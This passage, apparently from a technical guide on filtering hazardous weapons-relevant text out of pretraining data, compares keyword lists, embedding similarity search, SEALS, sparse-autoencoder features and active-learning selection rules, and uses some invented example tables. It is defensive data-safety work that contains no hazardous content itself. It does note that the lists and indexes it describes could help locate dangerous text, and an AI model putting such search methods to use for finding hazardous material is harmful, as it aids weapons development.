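The trained models' test scores are better evidence. On the version of the test that never shows the answer choices side by side, the model trained on data filtered with the list alone scored 24.4%, about the level of guessing. The list must have caught most of the text that teaches those answers. But experts wrote the questions from papers in the same collection, so the test covers knowledge whose vocabulary is already in the list.

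*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) set its recall target in advance. To filter out discussions of AI systems turning against people, its researchers wrote a keyword list by hand, aiming to catch all 230 positives in a labelled set of 529 documents while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Setting both limits is sensible because a list can reach full recall by flagging everything. But the researchers used the same 230 positives to design the list, and had found many of their documents by searching for science-fiction terms, so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the list catches other positives. A team should set some positives aside until the list is final, preferably ones found without keywords.

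### How much a list can enrich a sample

A keyword list's enrichment equals its recall divided by the share of the crawl it selects. A list that selects 8.42% of the crawl can therefore enrich a sample at most 11.9 times (1 / 0.0842), even if it catches every positive. Enrichment of 11.9 times is plenty for the broad target but far too little for the narrow one.

The narrow target needs a list that selects many fewer pages, even if it misses a lot of positives. The stricter lists in this table are invented, but they show the trade:

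| List | Share of crawl selected | Recall | Enrichment | Narrow positives in 75,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8.42% | 98% | 12 | 9 |
| Moderate | 0.5% | 70% | 140 | 105 |
| Strict | 0.05% | 40% | 800 | 600 |

The strict list gives by far the most training examples, but it would be a poor filter because it leaves 2,400 of the 4,000 narrow positives in the crawl. O'Brien and colleagues used one list both to choose pages for the judge and to decide which pages the classifier would read, so a hazardous page without two listed terms never reached the classifier. This saved computation, but running the classifier on every page would still have taken only a few per cent of the computation used for the training run, which seems reasonable to avoid depending on the list's recall.

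*WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes a large English web dataset, used a list of 36,289 terms to remove pages. One badly chosen word could delete a lot of good text, so the team kept the list conservative and added classifiers to catch toxic and pornographic text that it missed. A page was removed if it failed either check, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removes a page only if it fails both, so its second stage can't catch pages the list misses.

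Very few single terms are rare enough to make a strict list. A team can make the list stricter by requiring a match from each of two groups, such as subject terms and terms that indicate technical detail. Suppose one group matches 2% of the crawl and the other 1%. If the matches were unrelated, only 0.02% of pages (80,000) would contain both. Related words tend to occur together, so the real number might be ten times higher, or 800,000 pages. If half of the narrow positives were among those pages, labelling 75,000 of them would still find about 190 narrow positives. The list can also help people find weapons-relevant text, so the team should restrict access to it as it does for the labelled documents.

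### One hit or two, words or phrases

Requiring two hits instead of one removes many accidental matches. Suppose a harmless page contains 0.4 listed terms on average, a hazardous page contains five, and the terms occur independently. A one-hit rule would then select 33% of harmless pages and 99% of hazardous ones, while a two-hit rule would select 6% and 96%. The two-hit rule is better if the judge's time is the main constraint.

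The tradeoff gets worse when pages vary in length. A harmless page ten times as long would contain four listed terms on average, and the two-hit rule would select 91% of such pages. The rule would miss 74% of short hazardous pages that contain one listed term on average. Something like this probably happened in O'Brien and colleagues' project, where the judged pages seem to have been more than three times as long as the average page in the crawl. Counting hits per thousand words would help with the long pages, and a one-hit rule would help with the short ones. The team should also decide whether two uses of the same term count once or twice, and whether to count both terms when one is part of the other. If both count, a single phrase can trigger the two-hit rule.

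Single words catch more positives than phrases do, but they also match more harmless pages. Exact matching misses a phrase when a writer changes a hyphen, a plural or the word order. Ignoring capitals and hyphens and reducing words to their stems is an easy way to avoid many of these misses. Short abbreviations need particular care because they often mean something else in another field. O'Brien and colleagues looked at pages that their filter had removed from a question-and-answer site, and most appeared to be false positives. In one, a programmer asked how to make compiled software harder to reverse-engineer. The classifier had also failed to recognise that page as harmless, so the keyword list was not the only cause of the error.

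The COVID-19 pandemic caused similar trouble. The team had told the model to leave out terms that the pandemic made common, but non-technical pages about its economic and social effects were still a frequent source of false positives. The pos-ratio could not have prevented this, because it compares hazardous papers with other biology papers, and neither group resembles the news. Adding a few hundred thousand random web pages to the harmless side of the comparison would catch such terms before they reach the list. For the narrow target, the team can treat all of these pages as negative without labelling any.

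### Other languages

O'Brien and colleagues used an English crawl, so their figures do not apply to a multilingual one. Because some technical names and abbreviations stay the same across languages, an English list will match some foreign-language pages, mostly formal scientific ones. It will miss pages that use local names, another alphabet or inflected forms. In languages written without spaces, the matching software also has to detect word boundaries.

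Their classifier also had trouble with other languages. They noticed that translation exercises in the data for the last stage of training may have caused false positives, because the classifier had learned only from English text. A multilingual keyword list therefore finds pages that an English-only classifier cannot score reliably.

The team can start by translating the list, but one English term may have several translations, and a dictionary may not include the one that specialists use. It is better to have a model extract terms from hazardous documents written in the other language, as it did from the English papers. If there are none, the team can translate the English seeds, extract terms from the translations, and have a native speaker with the right expertise correct the result. The team should measure precision separately for each language, because a term that is rare in English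 may be an everyday word in another.

### Growing and pruning the list

People are not very good at thinking of keywords. Wankmüller (2022), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*, cites earlier research in which one person's list contained only a small part of the relevant vocabulary and overlapped little with another person's. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), researchers looked for paragraphs of internal advice that a US agency might withhold from a public-records release. A search for twelve plausible words found between 29% and 39% of the relevant paragraphs, while two simple classifiers trained on labelled paragraphs found between 72% and 87%.

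Those two classifiers used only word counts, so their advantage came from choosing and weighting words better. A similar classifier could therefore help grow a keyword list. The team trains a simple word-count classifier on the judge's labels, alongside the real filter classifier, and picks as candidates the words and phrases with the highest positive weights that aren't yet on the list. The judge checks each candidate separately, as in O'Brien and colleagues' second pass. The team then counts how many new pages the candidate would add and labels about a hundred of them.

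Suppose a candidate term for the narrow list adds 2,000 pages, and 3 of the 100 labelled ones are positive. The term probably adds about 60 new positives, and the positive rate among its pages is about 3,000 times that of the whole crawl, so the team should keep it. Another candidate adds 2 million pages, and none of the 100 labelled ones are positive. It may still add some positives, but they would be so rare among its pages that labels are better used on other searches.

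The same labels can help prune the keyword list. Every hit contains at least two terms, so the 74,865 judged hits contain at least 149,730 matches, an average of at least 24 for each of the 6,178 terms. Common terms must have far more, enough to estimate how often pages containing each one are positive. Removing the common terms with the lowest positive rates could shrink the 34.5 million hits considerably while losing few positives. O'Brien and colleagues do not describe pruning the list this way.

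Adding terms automatically, without labels, works less well. Wankmüller compared short keyword lists with several alternatives on German tweets about refugees, posts offensive to disabled people, and news articles about crude oil. Query expansion, which adds terms related to those already on the list, lowered performance more often than it raised it. Active learning with 1,000 labelled documents beat the best keyword lists by 0.19 to 0.48 in average F1 score. She used the lists alone to classify documents, which is harder than using them to choose pages for a judge, so an expanded list with lower precision can still be useful for sampling if it finds new kinds of positives. But the size of the gap suggests that a team should move on to a classifier fairly soon instead of perfecting its keywords.

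Language-model agents can now do much of this refining. In *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026), agents build search filters for a collection of biomedical papers. One agent judges a sample of each filter's hits, another studies the false hits and suggests changes, and a third revises the filters. The agents also judge text from excluded papers. The process stops when estimated precision reaches 80% and at most 15% of the excluded text they check is relevant, or when the number of filters reaches a limit.

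Neither stopping rule suits a rare target. Even a good list for the narrow target may have a precision of only 1%, so the first rule would keep the agents working until they had discarded most of the useful terms. The second rule would be far too easy to meet, because even if a list missed 90% of the narrow positives, only about 1 in 110,000 excluded pages would be positive, and a random sample of them would look clean. A better rule is to stop when the newest terms add hardly any positives per thousand labels.

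Even then, the list will contain only words from positives the team has already found, or words that often appear near those words. More rounds are unlikely to find hazardous pages that describe the same material in entirely different words.

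## Searching by embedding similarity

A hazardous page that avoids every term on a keyword list may still be close in meaning to the seeds, and a team can use embeddings to search for such pages. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a team can look for new positives among texts whose embeddings are similar to those of the seeds.

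### From text to nearest neighbours

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *x* and *y*:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

Here *x* · *y* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The scale differs between embedding models, so 0.7 might mean a near-copy in one and a loose connection in another. A team can choose a cut-off only by having the judge read documents at several levels of similarity.

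Comparing a seed with all 400 million embeddings gives an exact answer, but it is slow when a team has thousands of seeds. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, describe widely used software that gives approximate answers much faster. In one common design, the software sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance. It then compares each query with the cluster centres and searches only the nearest few clusters. With *N* documents, *K* clusters of equal size and *P* clusters searched, the number of comparisons is

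*K* + *P* × *N* / *K*

which is smallest when *K* = √(*PN*). For 400 million documents and 10 clusters searched, that means about 63,000 clusters and 126,000 comparisons per query, or about 3,200 times fewer than an exact search.

Real clusters are uneven, and the search misses some close neighbours because they sometimes lie just across a cluster border. In tests on image data, Douze and colleagues tuned the index to return the true nearest neighbour for 90% of queries. Search time then grew roughly as *N*^0.34, so a collection ten times as large took about 2.2 times as long to search.

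Memory is also manageable. If each embedding has 768 four-byte numbers, the embeddings for the whole crawl take up about 1.2 terabytes, and compressing each one to 64 bytes reduces that to 26 gigabytes. *Link and code* (2018) reports that searching compressed embeddings scales to billions of items on one ordinary server.

Creating the embeddings takes more compute than searching them, but a team has to do it only once, and the same embeddings serve both the broad and the narrow target. A model with 100 million parameters would need about 10^20 FLOPs to embed the crawl's 500 billion tokens, which is about 0.3% of the compute for the training run that O'Brien and colleagues reported.

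### Splitting long documents

A single embedding describes a whole document, so one hazardous paragraph in 50 pages barely changes the embedding. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If every document is a mixture of topics, each topic has a central point in the embedding space, and a document lies between the central points of its topics.

Suppose a document's embedding is the average of its topics' embeddings, weighted by each topic's share of the text, and the hazardous topic has a similarity of 0 to everything else in the document. If 2% of the text is hazardous, the document's similarity to a purely hazardous seed is about 0.02. A passage from the same document that is half hazardous would have a similarity of about 0.71.

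Mixed documents are common. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered medical text as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of the web documents, some but no more than a tenth in about 40%, and more than a tenth in 37%.

The usual remedy is to split each document into overlapping passages, embed each passage, and rank the document by its highest-scoring passage. If passages are 300 tokens long and start every 250 tokens, the crawl yields about 2 billion of them. Embedding them takes a fifth more compute because of the overlap, and if search time grows as it did in the image tests, each query takes about 1.7 times as long.

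Splitting documents into passages also gives long documents more chances of an accidental match. A book with 1,000 passages gets 1,000 chances, while a short forum post gets one, so long harmless documents will crowd the top of the ranking. Ranking documents only against others of similar length would help. An embedding of the whole document is also useful, because hazardous content can be spread so thinly that no single passage stands out.

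### A search from five seeds

Suppose a team has five seeds: three journal papers (seeds 1 to 3), a lecture transcript (seed 4) and a forum post (seed 5). The invented scores below show how similar five other documents are to each seed.

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Highest | Average | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repost of seed 1 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.66 | positive |
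| B: public-health paper | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.64 | negative |
| C: forum post on a new topic | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.46 | positive |
| D: ordinary science lecture | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.46 | negative |
| E: page in plain language | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 | positive |

If the team can label only three documents and ranks them by highest similarity, it labels A, C and B and finds two positives. If it ranks them by average similarity, it labels A, B and D (which scores slightly higher than C) and finds only the repost. Documents that resemble journal papers get higher averages because papers make up most of the seeds.

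Neither ranking reaches E. But suppose E has a similarity of 0.76 to C. Once the judge labels C positive, the team can use C as a sixth seed, and E moves ahead of D to the top of the remaining list. Searching in rounds can therefore find positives that are very different from the original seeds, as long as other positives lie between them in the embedding space.

A real search would retrieve perhaps 1,000 neighbours per seed. If that produced 4,000 different documents and 80 of them were positive for the narrow target, precision would be only 2%, but enrichment would be 2,000. The judge would reject the other 98%, mostly hard negatives like B. Similarity to positives alone can't separate these from true positives, but a classifier can because it also learns from the rejected documents.

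### SEALS

Coleman, Chou and colleagues combined the two in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020). Earlier active-learning methods scored every unlabelled item in each round, which was impractical for billions of items. Their method, SEALS, scores only the neighbours of items that already have labels:

1. Embed the labelled seed set, which includes both positives and negatives.
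2. Start a candidate pool with the *k* nearest neighbours of every labelled item.
3. Train a classifier on all the labels so far.
4. Score the candidates with a selection rule and have the best one labelled.
5. Move that item from the pool to the labelled set, and add its own *k* nearest neighbours to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the batch is full, then return to step 3. Stop when the labelling budget runs out.

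The selection rule can be almost anything, including uncertainty sampling or most-likely-positive sampling. The pool can't grow beyond *k* times the number of labels, so with 2,000 labels and *k* = 100, it would hold at most 200,000 documents, or 0.05% of the crawl.

Coleman and colleagues also proved a theorem about why such a small pool can be enough. They assume that a flat boundary separates positives from negatives, that the method can request a label for any point in the embedding space, and that any two points within a distance δ of each other are neighbours. Suppose a seed lies at a distance γ from the region spanned by seeds with the opposite label. At first, each round shrinks this gap by δ, because the search can only move from neighbour to neighbour. Once the gap falls below 2δ, each round halves it. If γ is 1 and δ is 0.1, about ten rounds bring the search close to the boundary,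 and ten more shrink the remaining gap about a thousandfold.

With embeddings of *d* dimensions, the number of labels needed to locate the boundary to within an error of ε is roughly proportional to

*d* × (γ/δ + log(*d*δ/ε))

if the seeds are varied enough. Random labelling needs a number that grows with 1/ε, while the best active learning needs one that grows only with log(1/ε). Restricting the search to neighbours therefore costs the extra γ/δ term but keeps the logarithm.

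But the second assumption removes the hardest part of the problem. A crawl contains only documents people happened to write, so there may be no chain of neighbours from the seeds to some group of positives. SEALS could then reach that group only by luck, through the neighbours of a random negative.

### What SEALS achieved on images

Most of the experiments used images. Each search began with 5 positives and 95 random negatives and continued in batches of 100 until it had 2,000 labels. The classifier was a logistic regression on the embeddings, and *k* was 100.

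ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers trained the embedding model on half of the categories and searched 639,906 images for 450 of the others, each of which made up between 0.11% and 0.20% of the pool. They also searched OpenImages, a collection of 6.8 million photographs, for 153 concepts. The rarest concept appeared in about 1 image in 50,000, which is only twice as common as the narrow target.

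The table compares SEALS with scoring the whole pool. Average precision measures how well the final classifier ranks new images, where 1 is a perfect score. The table gives its mean over all concepts. Recall here is the share of a concept's positives labelled by the end of the search.

| Selection rule | Images scored | Mean average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet* | | | |
| Uncertainty | all | 0.695 | 57.2% |
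| Uncertainty, SEALS | 6.6% | 0.695 | 56.9% |
| Most likely positive | all | 0.693 | 74.5% |
| Most likely positive, SEALS | 6.0% | 0.692 | 74.2% |
| *OpenImages* | | | |
| Uncertainty | all | 0.399 | 35.0% |
| Uncertainty, SEALS | 0.8% | 0.386 | 35.1% |
| Most likely positive | all | 0.398 | 35.1% |
| Most likely positive, SEALS | 0.8% | 0.386 | 35.1% |

On ImageNet, 2,000 random labels gave a mean average precision of 0.436, while labelling the whole pool gave 0.699. Active learning therefore achieved almost all of the possible improvement with 0.3% of the labels. Restricting the pool to neighbours did not reduce performance on ImageNet and reduced it only slightly on OpenImages, where raising *k* to 1,000 eliminated most of the loss.

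SEALS therefore reduces computation but not the number of labels needed, and the size of the reduction depends on the classifier. A logistic regression on stored embeddings needs only about 6 × 10^11 operations to score the whole crawl, which is trivial on current hardware, so a team using one may as well score every document. The small pool is much more useful with a classifier that reads the text itself. Running O'Brien and colleagues' small classifier on every document in each of the 19 rounds after the seed set would take about half as much computation as their training run.

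### Ten billion images and many near-copies

Coleman and colleagues also ran SEALS on 10 billion images from a large internet company, with hired annotators labelling images as the method selected them. They raised *k* to as much as 10,000. With uncertainty sampling and 1,500 labels, SEALS examined about 0.1% of the images and reached a mean average precision of 0.504, compared with 0.508 for scoring all of them. Each selection round took seconds on one 24-core machine, while scoring everything took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores. SEALS found about a hundred times as many positives as random sampling.

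Most-likely-positive sampling had worked well on the smaller collections but produced a poor classifier here. The researchers suspect that it kept selecting near-copies of images it already had. This is plausible because near-copies add little to a classifier, but the researchers did not test it.

Web crawls have the same problem because people repost, quote and mirror pages. Before a search, a team should group near-copies and have the judge label one document from each group. The team can then copy that label to the rest of the group, since the filter still has to remove every hazardous copy. Copies that differ by a paragraph need more care, because that paragraph may be the hazardous one.

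### The one experiment on text

The only text experiment in the paper went much worse. Coleman and colleagues searched 14 million sentences from Goodreads book reviews for spoilers, which made up 3.2% of the data. With 2,000 labels, no selection rule produced a better classifier than random sampling did. With up to 100,000 labels, the active-learning classifiers were worse than the one trained on randomly sampled sentences.

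The pool held about 455,000 spoilers, so 2,000 labels could have covered at most 0.44% of them. The search's recall was 0.17%, which means more than a third of the 2,000 labelled sentences were spoilers, whereas random sampling would have found about 64. The classifier gained nothing from the spoilers the search found, but a team that only counted them would have thought the search was going well.

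The likely cause is that spoilers have little in common. Their average cosine similarity was 0.004, compared with 0.453 for images of the same ImageNet concept and 0.361 in OpenImages. What counts as a spoiler depends on each book's plot, and the researchers used a general-purpose embedding model with no information about which events mattered. Hazardous technical documents share more vocabulary and subject matter, so they should form tighter groups than spoilers do. But no comparable experiment has tested SEALS on such documents, and the image results are weak evidence of how well it would work on them.

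### Scattered positives

The OpenImages results also varied a lot with how tightly a concept's images clustered. The researchers linked each positive to its nearest neighbours and measured the share of positives in the largest connected group. That share was 87% for "blackberry", whose images look alike, and most-likely-positive sampling with SEALS found 78% of the positives. For "electric blue", which can describe cars, dresses or birds, the share was 19% and the same method found 12%.

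A definition of hazardous text could resemble either concept. If it covers a few technical subjects, positives probably form a few tight groups, and searching from a handful of seeds in each group will find the rest. If it covers any text that gives practical help towards some kind of harm, positives may be scattered across many subjects, with harmless documents around each one. The narrow target could well be of this second kind, because it depends on the level of detail as well as the subject, and embeddings mostly capture the subject.

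A team can check whether similarity search is likely to work by computing the similarities among its seeds, which takes little compute. If each seed's nearest neighbour among the other seeds is no closer to it than a typical harmless document, the search will mostly return harmless documents. In that case, more seeds would help only if they filled the gaps between the existing ones, and splitting the definition into narrower parts and searching for each separately may work better.

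### When embeddings group documents by source

Embeddings also capture style, source and language, which can affect similarity more than subject does. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to developers often filling each training batch with texts from a single source, which can leave different sources in separate regions of the embedding space.

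Tests of this effect used pairs of documents about the same event. In one test, ten embedding models had to match a Wikipedia summary of a US Supreme Court case with a summary of the same case from LexisNexis, a legal database. The models ranked the right summary first in only 18% to 31% of searches. A difference in language was a bigger obstacle. In searches between German and Italian, a multilingual model ranked the matching summary of a Swiss court case first about 18% of the time.

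Embedding search can miss many hazardous documents when a team's seeds all come from one genre. If the seeds are journal papers, their nearest neighbours will mostly be other journal papers, many of them harmless, and a forum post with the same hazardous content will rank far lower. The search may seem productive for many rounds while returning only scientific literature.

Fan and colleagues reduced the effect with linear concept erasure. This method uses a source or language label for each document to find the directions in the embedding space that predict the label, then removes them while changing the embeddings as little as possible. After erasure, the right Supreme Court summary came first in 31% to 41% of searches, and the Swiss figure rose from 18% to 83%. Performance on unrelated search tests did not fall.

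The method needs a label for every document used to fit it, and it did not help with news articles from dozens of small sources. A crawl has millions of websites, so a team would have to label documents by broad format instead, such as paper, forum, news or transcript. Fan and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it. If nearly all labelled positives are papers, erasure will also remove some of the information that distinguishes hazardous documents, because that information will look like a feature of papers.

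A simpler option is to retrieve the nearest neighbours separately within each format, so that forum posts are ranked only against other forum posts. The team can also use rewritten seeds as queries, like those O'Brien and colleagues made for training. The embeddings of these rewrites should be closer to those of real lectures and articles than the embeddings of the original papers are.

### Choosing a varied first batch from examples

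A team with a few examples and no classifier has to choose its first batch by similarity alone, and the documents most similar to the examples are often near-copies of each other. *STENCIL* (Beck, Iyer and Iyer, 2024) proposes scoring the batch as a whole. In one version, the score is each example's similarity to the closest document in the batch, summed over the examples, plus each batch document's similarity to the closest example, summed over the batch. The method builds the batch one document at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most.

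With the invented scores above, it would choose A first. It would then choose C, the positive on a new topic, because adding C would bring the score to 5.50, while adding B would bring it to only 5.26. C adds more because the batch already has a close match for the journal papers but none for the forum post.

Beck and colleagues tested several versions on three sets of short messages, in which between 1 in 7 and 1 in 19 messages belonged to the rare class. They wrote 15 to 25 examples for each set, used each method to choose 50 to 144 messages to label, and trained a classifier on the result. One comparison method was to choose the messages that shared the most words with the same examples. The table shows F1 scores for the rare class as percentages.

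| How the method chose messages | YouTube spam | Text-message spam | Tweets by sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.0 | 17.5 | 33.2 |
| Words shared with the examples | 59.9 | 33.4 | 24.3 |
| Best method that used no examples | 26.8 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| STENCIL, version that most rewards variety | 77.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |

The paper reports gains of 17 to 40 points over other methods, but those figures use the best version for each dataset, chosen afterwards. Another version scored only 27.9 on the text messages. The version in the table is a fairer choice, since it beat every comparison method on all three sets. Its score also rose with the number of seed examples, from 58 with 3 YouTube examples to 77 with all 15, so it's worth writing or finding a dozen more before the first search.

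### Using keywords and embeddings together

In those tests, embeddings made much better use of a few examples than word matching did, but they might not beat a well-built keyword list. The word matching was crude, the messages were short, and O'Brien and colleagues drew their keyword list from 15,231 papers rather than 20 sentences.

Keyword and embedding searches also miss different things. A keyword search finds a rare technical name anywhere in a 300-page document, even if the rest is about something else, and anyone can see why a page matched. An embedding search finds paraphrases, misspellings and plain-language explanations, but it can miss a single decisive detail in a passage of ordinary text. A team should therefore send the judge documents from both searches, including those that only one of them found.

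Suppose each of the two searches selects 200,000 documents and finds 40% of the 4,000 narrow positives. If their misses were independent, the two together would find 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 2,560 positives. Keeping only the documents that both searches selected would leave 640 positives. In practice, both searches start from the same seeds, so their misses will overlap more and the combined figure would probably fall between 40% and 64%. The combined set would contain at most 400,000 documents, so the enrichment would still be at least 400.

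Keyword counts and similarity scores aren't on the same scale, so giving each search its own share of the labels is easier than merging the rankings. Documents that only the embedding search found should get a generous share, since the ones the judge marks positive can supply new terms for the keyword list. The team should record which search found each document. The index needs the same protection as the labelled files, because anyone with the index and the seeds can find the most hazardous text in the crawl within seconds.

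### Finding examples through a model's internal features

All of these searches need at least a few positive examples. Rathi and Radford found medical text without any by using a sparse autoencoder. This network breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable subject.

They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another used the description to decide whether the feature was medical. They discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above their average). They then extended each mark to adjacent tokens with any response from a medical feature,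 and repeated this until nothing changed. This step captures whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where the strongest response might be to "catheter" alone.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire crawl would take too much computation. For the crawl in this example, it would take up to 29% of the computation used in O'Brien and colleagues' training run. Rathi and Radford instead labelled tokens from 128,000 documents and trained a classifier on them, using a 224-million-parameter language model. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, measured against the feature-based labels, not expert ones.

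They used it to remove medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The labels were evidently good enough to build an effective filter, at least for medicine.

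For a rare target, the same features could supply a first set of candidates. A team would choose features whose descriptions match its definition, run the large model on a sample of keyword hits, and send the documents with the most marked tokens to the judge. This might work for the broad target, which covers scientific subjects that a model is likely to represent separately, but it is much less promising for the narrow one. Rathi and Radford warn that in harder domains, the autoencoders of small models may not have varied enough features to label tokens accurately. Medicine is also an easy case, since their document classifier marked 18% of web documents as medical, and a model trained on that much medical text is likely to develop features for it.

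## Choosing which documents to label next

By this point the keyword and embedding searches have given the team a few hundred labels, perhaps with several dozen narrow positives among them. That is enough to train a rough classifier, and the team can use its scores to decide what the judge should read next. This is active learning, and it proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on all the labels so far.
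2. Score every document in the pool. The score *p* is the estimated probability that the document is positive.
3. Use a selection rule to pick a batch of documents.
4. Have the judge label the batch.
5. Move the batch from the pool to the training set and return to step 1.

The classifier used to choose documents can differ from the final filter. A logistic regression on stored embeddings is much faster, and the team can train the filter on the same labels at the end. However, the documents most useful for training one model may be less useful for training the other.

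### Three selection rules

Two common rules carry out uncertainty sampling. One picks the documents with the highest entropy, which for two labels is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. The other rule picks the documents with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. With two labels, the margin is |*p* − (1 − *p*)|, which equals 2|*p* − 0.5|.

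For two labels, both rules rank documents identically because the margin and entropy each depend only on how far *p* is from 0.5. As that distance grows, the margin increases and entropy decreases. The rankings can differ if the judge sorts documents into three or more tiers.

Most-likely-positive sampling simply picks the highest *p*. Here are six documents with invented scores:

| Document | Score | Entropy | Margin | Judge's label |
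|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near-copy of a seed | 0.97 | 0.194 | 0.94 | positive |
| B: lecture transcript | 0.81 | 0.701 | 0.62 | positive |
| C: public-health page | 0.56 | 0.990 | 0.12 | negative |
| D: forum post | 0.47 | 0.997 | 0.06 | positive |
| E: ordinary science article | 0.22 | 0.760 | 0.56 | negative |
| F: page in plain language | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.96 | positive |

Entropy and margin both rank the documents in the order D, C, E, B, A, F, and F comes last under every rule. With a batch of two, uncertainty sampling picks D and C, which gives one positive and one hard negative. Most-likely-positive sampling picks A and B, which are both positive, but the classifier learns almost nothing from A.

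### Evidence from legal review

Some of the best comparisons of these rules come from research on legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit must search its own files for everything relevant to the other side's request. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, simulated eight such searches in collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. The share of relevant documents ranged from 0.25% to 3.92% across the searches. Most-likely-positive and uncertainty sampling both started with 1,000 documents from a keyword search, while a third method trained only on random documents. All three worked in batches of 1,000.

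In all eight, reviewers found more relevant documents for the same amount of reading with most-likely-positive sampling than with training on random documents. It was also generally better than uncertainty sampling, which could match it only if reviewers stopped training at the ideal moment, which they could have identified only in hindsight. In a follow-up, *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) found that the method also worked without tuning when it started from a single relevant document or a short query. By the time *Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) appeared, most-likely-positive sampling had performed best in every controlled study in legal review.

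Cormack and Grossman counted every document read against a method and every relevant document found in its favor, so labeling an irrelevant document hurt the method's score even if the label improved the classifier. Their results are therefore weaker evidence for a team that mainly wants a good filter.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) compared the same rules on 4,725 labelled tweets, starting from five hateful tweets and five harmless ones. Most-likely-positive sampling again beat uncertainty sampling in both F1 score and the number of hateful tweets found, with the largest lead in the first fifth of the labelling. Active learning found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labels. The F1 score combined human labels with predictions for the remaining tweets, so it too depended partly on how many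 hateful tweets each rule found.

### Why early uncertainty is misleading

Uncertainty sampling works well only if the documents scored near *p* = 0.5 are hard to classify. They usually aren't when the classifier was trained on few positives. Suppose the training set contains five hazardous journal papers and 95 random web pages. Formal prose and reference lists separate the two groups almost as well as hazardous content does, so the classifier may give middling scores to harmless science blogs and very low scores to hazardous forum posts. The team would then label documents that are borderline academic rather than borderline hazardous.

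A second problem is that positives are much rarer in the crawl than in the training set, so the classifier's scores overstate the chance that a crawled document is positive. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities for the training set, which is 5% positive. A document that scores 0.5 must then have features 19 times as common among positives as among negatives (95/5). In the crawl, where narrow positives are 1 in 100,000, the chance that such a document is positive is only about 1 in 5,300. For the broad target, it would be about 1 in 6.

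A narrow document with a true 50% chance of being positive would need features about 100,000 times as common among positives as among negatives, and this classifier would give it a score of about 0.9998. So the documents that are truly uncertain get some of the highest scores. Most-likely-positive sampling will therefore find many hard negatives as well as positives, at least until the classifier becomes accurate. Rahman and colleagues gave much the same reason for preferring it for rare hate speech.

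A newer rule tries to combine the two approaches. Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, give each item this score and select the highest:

- 1 − |0.5 − *p*| if *p* is at least 0.5
- *p* if it is below 0.5

This puts every predicted positive ahead of every predicted negative and, among the predicted positives, starts with the least certain. In the example above, it would choose C and B.

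The researchers tested the rule on three image collections, where the median category made up 0.56%, 0.06% and 0.01% of the images. Each search started with one positive and five negatives and ran for 25 rounds of ten labels. To measure variety, the researchers divided each category's images into 32 clusters and counted the share of clusters in which a search had found at least one image. The table shows the results with one of the two embedding models they tried:

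| Selection rule | Everyday objects (0.56%) | Varied photographs (0.06%) | Plant species (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.899 | 0.804 | 0.678 |
| Most likely positive | 0.877 | 0.776 | 0.628 |
| Positive-first | 0.954 | 0.844 | 0.684 |

The advantage nearly disappeared on the plants, which were the rarest and most finely divided categories. With the other embedding model, positive-first and uncertainty sampling tied on these categories. Most-likely-positive sampling covered small categories best but did badly on large ones, where it kept returning similar images.

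The narrow target is hard to match to one of these cases, because it is extremely rare but still has 4,000 positives, many of them probably reposts. On the first two collections, more than 80% of the images that positive-first sampling selected were positive. But if a rough classifier scored 400,000 documents in the crawl above 0.5, at most 1% of them could be narrow positives, and the share would be even lower among those nearest 0.5. A team would therefore do better to start with the highest scores and switch to the positive-first rule once a good share of the top documents are positive.

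### Positives that the rules never select

Document F belongs to a missed cluster. No labelled positive resembles it, so the classifier gives it a score of 0.02 and no rule selects it for labelling. The next classifier therefore learns nothing about it, and it goes unselected again. Uncertainty sampling stalled for this reason in Attenberg and Provost's experiments.

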